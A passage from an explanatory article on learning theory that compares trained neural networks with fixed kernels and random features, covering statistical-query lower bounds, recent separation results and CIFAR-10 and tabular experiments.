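The class does not contradict the main theorem, because it is hard for gradient descent too. Suppose the inputs are uniform on the target's line. For most choices of the labels, a query with tolerance τ has nearly the same answer for all but a fraction of order 1/(√N·τ²) of the N lines, so a learner needs at least about √N·τ² queries. The main theorem may still be true, but this proof does not establish it.

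### The precision condition

The first step requires b·c² to be at least a constant times log(Tp/δ), where δ is the extra error that the conversion to queries may add. In the example above, with δ = 0.01 and ignoring the constant, batches need about 2,000 examples. With much finer precision, the averaged gradient reveals individual examples, since one example can change the average by 1/b.

Emmanuel Abbe and colleagues proved in 2021 that mini-batch gradient descent on a specially built network can simulate any efficient learning algorithm if the gradient precision c is below 1/(8b), where b is the batch size. Such a network can learn parities under every input distribution by simulating Gaussian elimination, a method for solving linear equations. With b = 2,000, c must be below about 0.00006. Neither result covers precisions between 0.00006 and 0.1.

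Karchmer and Malach conclude that their theorem cannot hold below 1/(8b), because parities would need too many random features. This is proven for the squared loss, but their theorem uses the 0/1 loss, and nobody has shown that parities need more than polynomially many random features in n under that loss. Their proof does fail without the precision condition, because parities have exponential SQ dimension.

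### An open problem about exact maps

Feldman, Kamath and Srebro (2026), in *Is the Power of Deep Learning over Linear Models Inherently Distribution Dependent?*, posed a related question at the learning theory conference COLT. They ask whether every class that a network can learn with gradient descent under any input distribution is also learnable with a linear model, and whether the same is true of classes that statistical queries can learn. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *VALG*, a paper about an AI system for research in learning theory, give the formal versions. For every error below 1/4, is there a constant C such that

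- a fully connected ReLU network with S parameters that learns the class by T steps of SGD implies dc ≤ C·T·S, and
- an algorithm that learns the class with m queries of tolerance τ implies dc ≤ C·m/τ²?

Here dc is the exact dimension complexity, so the problem is about one fixed map that gets the sign right on every input, even though the learner may err on almost a quarter of them. It does not cover random maps or maps with small errors.

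Patel's *A Separation Between Distribution-Free SQ Learning and Dimension Complexity* (September 2026) answered the part about queries in the negative. The input has n = m³ bits, divided into m known blocks of m² bits. Each function has a list of conditions on single bits for every block, such as "bit 3 is 1 and bit 8 is 0", and outputs yes if at least one block meets all its conditions. By Razborov and Sherstov's result, an exact map for this class needs 2^(Ω(m)) = 2^(Ω(n^(1/3))) features.

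Patel's learning algorithm needs far fewer queries. If either answer has probability below ½ − 1/(10m), always predicting the other is right with probability above ½ + 1/(10m). Otherwise, some block meets all its conditions with probability at least 1/(3m). A predictor that outputs yes exactly when this block's conditions are all met is right on every input whose answer is no and on some of the others, so it is right with probability at least ½ + 1/(5m). An algorithm that Ilias Diakonikolas, Daniel Kane and Lisheng Ren published in 2025 finds a predictor almost as accurate, using a number of queries exponential in roughly the cube root of the block size. Boosting then reduces the error to 1%, which is possible because the algorithm succeeds under every input distribution, including the reweighted ones that boosting uses. The total is 2^(Õ(n^(2/9))) queries, where the tilde hides logarithmic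 factors in the exponent, and the tolerance is one over a number of the same form.

### A network that learns Patel's class

Patel's algorithm is not a neural network, but *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features* (Barzilai, 2026) proves that gradient training of a two-layer ReLU network learns the same class under every input distribution. The network's inputs are each bit and its negation, and each hidden unit takes input from a single block. Training consists of one step on the hidden layer, using only the sign of each gradient entry, followed by ordinary SGD on the output weights.

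In the first step, Barzilai adds independent random noise to the bias of each hidden unit for each example, so each unit responds to its own random subset of the examples. By chance, a few units respond only to a small set of examples that all meet the conditions of their block. The gradient step raises such a unit's weights on every bit value that occurs in this set. For a new example, the unit's input then falls by 1 for each bit value that never occurred in the set.

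For example, suppose a block of three bits must satisfy x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and a unit responds to the examples 100 and 101. The values x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 never occur in these examples, and both violate the conditions. A new block 011 contains both values, so the unit counts two violations in it and none in 100. With few examples, the unit may also count harmless values as violations. Combining many units with different biases and starting weights corrects for this and gives an accurate test for the block.

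Useful units are extremely rare, so the network must be enormous. Barzilai ignores the exact counts above a cutoff r. A small r requires a unit to respond to as many as m²/r examples at once, and a large r requires a polynomial of degree about √r to separate zero violations from a few. Each requirement makes the width exponential in the respective quantity, and r = m^(4/3) balances them at m^(2/3). The total training time is at most

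exp(O(m^(2/3)·log²(m/ε))),

whereas an exact feature map needs at least 2^(cm) features for some constant c > 0. With all constants set to 1 and ε = 0.1, the first number drops below the second only when m exceeds about 300 million, which corresponds to inputs of more than 10²⁵ bits.

Barzilai considers the open problem resolved because it concerned natural networks and gradient-based algorithms. But the formal version specifies a fully connected network and plain SGD, whereas this network is given the blocks in advance and its training needs the injected noise. Barzilai names ordinary SGD without noise as the next question.

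### The same class with a few errors allowed

Patel and Barzilai compare learners that are allowed errors with a feature map that must be exact. A map that is also allowed small errors needs far fewer features for this class, even if it is fixed.

To see this, we mark the bit values in each block that would violate the conditions. The answer is no exactly when every block contains at least one marked value. Razborov and Sherstov's function has the same form, so the random polynomials from the previous section give a score that has the right sign on any given input with probability at least 1 − ε. These polynomials have degree T of order log m·log(m/ε).

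As with the parities, the products of bit values in these polynomials can serve as fixed features. For any given input distribution, some choice of weights then errs on at most a fraction ε of the inputs. Each product involves at most T bit values from the same block, so for constant ε the number of features is m^(O(log²m)). This number grows much more slowly than the 2^(Ω(m)) required for exact representation or the proven bound on Barzilai's training time.

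The network may still have a computational advantage. The small map guarantees only that some weights have a small 0/1 error. Those weights can give very large scores on the inputs they misclassify, so minimising the hinge loss may fail to find them, and minimising the 0/1 loss directly is not a convex problem.

### Random maps remain an open case

If Karchmer and Malach's main theorem is correct, random maps with polynomially many features can match distribution-free gradient descent at the precision the theorem assumes. The lower bound for Patel's class does not contradict this, because it applies to exact representation, and a small map can represent the class if some errors are allowed.

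To prove that trained networks can learn what no random feature map can, we would need a class that networks learn under every distribution but for which random maps need more features than any polynomial in the training time. Under the 0/1 loss, the circuit barrier makes this hard to prove for an explicit class, because a proof would typically also show that depth-2 threshold circuits cannot compute the class efficiently.

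Zhang and colleagues' AI system obtained one partial result about random maps. Suppose ReLU networks without biases, with S parameters and L layers, learn a class to error ε under every input distribution. Suppose also that, with probability at least 1 − ε over the starting weights, no hidden unit can switch on or off for any input during training. Then a random map with at most S^L features has an average error of at most 2ε. Each feature corresponds to a path from an input bit to the output in the network at initialisation, and equals that bit if all units on the path are active and 0 otherwise. The second assumption is close to lazy training, and it excludes networks like Barzilai's, whose first training step changes which inputs activate a unit.

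The system's other result on the SGD question covers two-layer networks without biases and classes in which flipping every input bit flips the label. Because max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z, such a network's outputs at x and −x differ by a linear function of x. If the network learns the class under every distribution with an error below 1/(2(n + 1)), then every function in the class is exactly a linear classifier on the n raw bits.

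## How do fixed kernels compare with trained networks in experiments?

The theorems concern targets such as parities and polynomials, so they don't show how much worse a fixed kernel does than a trained network on photographs, proteins or tabular data. The early measurements used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing.

### Convolutional kernels on CIFAR-10

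A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in an image. In 2019, Arora and colleagues showed how to compute the exact NTK of such a network at infinite width. They compared this kernel with trained networks of 1,024 channels per layer, using the squared loss for both and no data augmentation, batch normalisation or weight decay. Some networks end with global average pooling, which averages each channel over all positions. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

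| Layers | Network | Kernel | Network with pooling | Kernel with pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60.0 | 64.5 | 63.8 | 70.5 |
| 6 | 64.1 | 66.0 | 83.8 | 76.7 |
| 11 | 69.5 | 65.9 | 82.9 | 77.4 |
| 21 | 75.6 | 64.1 | 83.3 | 77.1 |

The kernels were more accurate than the trained networks at three layers but less accurate at eleven. Without pooling, increasing the depth raised the network's accuracy by 16 points but did not improve the kernel's.

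Arora and colleagues also tested random finite-width kernels on two of the classes, airplanes and cars. They drew networks with 128 channels and used the gradients at initialisation as features. With eleven layers and no pooling, the median accuracy over ten draws was 87.8%, compared with 93.1% for the exact kernel. With pooling, the median was 56.6%, barely better than guessing, while the exact kernel got 95.4%. Numerical error may explain part of this, because even the exact three-layer pooled kernel got only 71% on these two classes, about the same as on all ten.

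In *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020) compared the random kernel, its infinite-width limit and the trained network on CIFAR-10, using 45,000 images for training and 5,000 for choosing settings. They got the random kernel by linearising a finite network around its starting weights and subtracting its initial output.

| Test accuracy (%) | Fully connected | Convolutional | Convolutional with pooling |
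|---|---|---|---|
| One linearised network | 52.1 | 58.9 | about 70 |
| Average of 64 linearised networks | 58.0 | 65.5 | – |
| Infinite-width NTK | 58.3 | 66.8 | 77.0 |
| Trained network, small learning rate | 51.7 | 58.1 | 81.7 |
| Trained network, tuned | 55.4 | 77.5 | 82.4 |

Without pooling, a network trained at a small learning rate did about as well as its linearisation, as the theory of lazy training predicts. The infinite-width kernel beat both by 6 to 9 points. Averaging the predictions of 64 random draws recovered most of that difference, so the loss came mainly from the randomness of a single draw, even though the fully connected network has more than ten million gradient features. (The infinite-width kernel also had a tuned ridge penalty, which the linearised networks lacked.)

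The tuned networks used early stopping, weight decay and larger learning rates, and the last two move training away from the kernel regime. Together, the three changes added 19 points for the convolutional network without pooling but only 4 for the fully connected one, which still did worse than its kernel. The pooled network outperformed its kernel even at a small learning rate. That network's linearisation had not fitted the training data after more than ten million steps, so the 70% probably understates what the random kernel can achieve.

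Lee and colleagues found that the conjugate kernel usually does slightly better than the NTK, although it corresponds to training only the last layer. With pooling, image preprocessing and augmentation, the conjugate kernel reached 84.8% and the NTK 83.7%. It also needs about half as much memory and computing time as the NTK.

### Kernels taken from a trained network

Any network has a tangent kernel at its current weights, so we can compute the NTK after training instead of before. *Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels* (Kaplan, Kotliar and Sengupta, 2026) does this for a network that predicts the temperature below which a material becomes superconducting. The input is 120 numbers that describe the material's chemical composition, and the data cover about 16,000 compounds.

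| Predictor | Mean error (kelvin) | Root-mean-square error (kelvin) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 2.11 | 7.20 |
| Regression with the NTK after training | 2.24 | 7.61 |
| Regression with the NTK at initialisation | 21.7 | 31.9 |

The tenfold difference between the two kernels exaggerates the value of training. The network's average prediction was 17.5 K and its mean error was 2.11 K, so the true average is at most 19.6 K. Always predicting zero would therefore give a smaller mean error than the initial kernel did. Regression with the initial kernel failed, so the comparison is weak evidence about what a well-chosen fixed kernel could achieve.

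It is less surprising that the trained kernel matched the network. Take a ReLU network without biases and with L layers of weights. Multiplying all its weights by a number c > 0 multiplies its output by cᴸ, and differentiating at c = 1 gives

f(x; θ) = (1/L) · ⟨θ, ∇f(x; θ)⟩.

Such a network is a linear predictor on its own gradient features, so regression on the trained features can recover the network's function if it finds the right weights. The lower bounds for kernels don't apply to the kernel defined by these features, because training used the labels to shape it.

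Training also changed which materials are similar under the kernel. At initialisation, distances largely followed differences in composition. After training, two directions accounted for 92% of the variation between compounds. The trained kernel placed CeCoIn₅ close to YbRh₂Si₂, which shares no element with it but has similar electronic behaviour.

In *Deep learning versus kernel learning* (2020), Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues studied when a network acquires its useful features. They trained a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (similar images in 100 classes), linearised it at various points, and from there trained only the linear model. When they linearised after three or four passes through the data, the final error was at most a third of the error with the NTK at initialisation. Linearising after 30 to 90 passes gave a model that matched a network trained for all 200.

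Large learning rates explain only part of the early advantage. Fort and colleagues also continued training the full network at a very low learning rate, and it still beat the linear model if they switched during the first few passes through the data. When they switched later, the difference disappeared. The experiment somewhat favors the kernel, because the linear model starts from the network's predictions at the time of the switch, and because Fort and colleagues stopped its training at the point of lowest test error.

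With very little data, the features a network learns may not help. *Fast Margin Maximization via Dual Acceleration* (2021) describes experiments with AlexNet, an early convolutional network, trained on only 128 images. In one experiment, kernels from later in training had lower test error than earlier ones, and the final kernel had exactly the same error as the network. But the paper notes that feature learning can overfit such a small sample.

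### Kernels that learn their features

A kernel can also adapt to the labels without a neural network. The best-known method is the recursive feature machine, which Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan and colleagues published in 2024. It starts with an ordinary kernel such as the Gaussian and a matrix M equal to the identity, then repeats three steps.

1. Fit kernel ridge regression to the transformed inputs Mx.
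2. Compute the gradient of the fitted function f at each training input, and average the products ∇f ∇fᵀ. The result is a matrix G that measures how strongly f varies in each direction.
3. Replace M by a power of G, usually G^(1/2) or G^(1/4).

Suppose the inputs have two coordinates and the fitted function is 3x₁. Its gradient is (3, 0) everywhere, so G has a 9 in its first diagonal entry and zeros elsewhere. With the power ½, M multiplies x₁ by 3 and x₂ by 0, so the next round's kernel does not depend on x₂. In practice the first fit is imperfect, so the weights on irrelevant coordinates shrink over several rounds, usually ten at most.

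This addresses the main weakness of fixed kernels in high dimension. If only five of 100 inputs matter, a general quadratic function of those five has 15 degree-2 monomials, compared with 5,050 for all 100.

In *xRFM*, Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) combined the method with a tree that splits the data into groups of at most about 60,000 examples and learns separate features in each. They compared it with 31 other methods on TALENT, a collection of 300 data tables with 500 to 100,000 training examples each. The other methods included tuned neural networks, boosted decision trees and TabPFN-v2, a network pretrained for tabular data. xRFM ranked first on the 100 regression tables and third on the 200 classification tables. On 17 larger tables with 70,000 to 500,000 examples, it ranked first in regression and second in classification.

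On the regression tables, xRFM also clearly beat kernel ridge regression with a fixed kernel, and it beat the original recursive feature machine. The comparison with the fixed kernel does not isolate the effect of learned features, because xRFM also chooses among more kernels and splits the data. Splitting the data with a tree saves computing time and also lets xRFM learn different features for different parts of the data. In an artificial example, the target depends on three of the inputs if x₀ is positive and on three others if it is not. xRFM split the data on x₀ and found the right three inputs on each side, whereas a single recursive feature machine can only treat all seven inputs as relevant.

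Recursive feature machines suit tables because often only a few columns, or combinations of them, matter for the prediction. They have also reproduced some behaviour once associated with neural networks, such as grokking, where a model starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. They still performed worse than networks on mathematical tasks with corrupted training data, and *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) proposes a modified algorithm to close this gap.

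### More images, and other kinds of data

The size of the kernel matrix kept the early comparisons small. In *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples*, Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2023) spread the computation over many machines. Their largest kernel matrix, for five million images, took up about 100 terabytes.

In one experiment, the CIFAR-10 training set was expanded to a million images by flipping, cropping and recolouring the originals. A ten-layer convolutional kernel with pooling reached 91.2% accuracy, while a trained network of the same type reached 96.0%. On CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set, the kernel reached 79.4% and the network 89.8%. The kernel made about twice as many mistakes as the network on both test sets.

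Without augmentation, the kernel was about 3 points ahead of the tuned fully connected network in Lee and colleagues' experiments. With augmentation, the network was ahead, reaching 69.4% while the kernel reached 64.1% on the million images. For convolutional networks without pooling, augmentation reduced the network's lead from 11 points to 4. The gap between kernels and networks therefore doesn't always widen as the training set grows.

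Augmented images are variations on the same 50,000 photographs, so Adlam and colleagues used CIFAR-5m, a larger set of separate images from a generative model trained on CIFAR-10. With 1.6 million of these images, the pooled kernel got 89.1% on the CIFAR-10 test set. ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network, got 89.0% after training on CIFAR-5m. Over four to five orders of magnitude in the number of training images, the kernels' test loss fell as a power of that number, and it fell fastest for the most elaborate kernels. Adlam and colleagues did not train networks at each size, so these curves can't show whether the gap between kernels and networks would close with more data.

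On other kinds of data, the fixed kernels were often competitive.

| Task | Measure | Infinite-width kernel | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet, 100,000 images in 200 classes, no augmentation | Accuracy | 44.7% | ResNet-18 43.1%, ConvMixer-16 45.4% |
| Activity of 350,000 small molecules | Average precision | 0.265 | Two plain graph networks 0.202 and 0.227, best known method 0.301 |
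| Effects of mutations in a virus protein, six ways of splitting the data | Rank correlation | Higher on three splits | Best earlier method higher on the other three |

The largest lead in the protein task was 0.64 to 0.48. Adlam and colleagues suggest that kernels are most promising for medium-sized scientific data sets like these. Architecture still matters for such data, since they used kernels from one-dimensional convolutional networks for the proteins and graph networks for the molecules.

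### Settings that move the results

Many of the differences above are only a few percentage points, and choices unrelated to learned features can change accuracy by as much. Lee and colleagues tried ZCA whitening, which rescales the images so that neighbouring pixels are less correlated. It raised the pooled NTK from 77.0% to 83.2% and the network from 80.6% to 83.8%, shrinking the gap from 3.6 points to 0.6. For the fully connected architecture, whitening raised the kernel's accuracy but lowered the network's.

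Rounding errors can also make a kernel look weaker than it is. Pooled convolutional kernels have many tiny eigenvalues, and Lee and colleagues found that 32-bit rounding errors swamp them once there are about 10,000 training examples. Approximations cause a similar problem. On 1.6 million images, Adlam and colleagues found that the Nyström method and three other approximations were clearly less accurate than solving the full problem.

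Turning off augmentation and weight decay to compare both methods under the same conditions can put networks at a disadvantage, because in some architectures these techniques help networks more than kernels. The choice of architecture can also matter more than feature learning. On CIFAR-10, the pooled convolutional kernel, which learns no features, reached 77% accuracy, while a tuned fully connected network reached 55%.

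The experiments also test only a few kernels, whereas the lower bounds cover every kernel. The best accuracy of a fixed kernel on CIFAR-10 rose from 77.4% in 2019 to 89.8% in 2020, with a kernel by Vaishaal Shankar and colleagues, and to 91.2% in 2023. Lee and colleagues report that the 2020 kernel's settings were tuned on the test set, so part of that gain is suspect. The 2020 kernel also corresponds to no finite network, so there is no trained version to compare it with.
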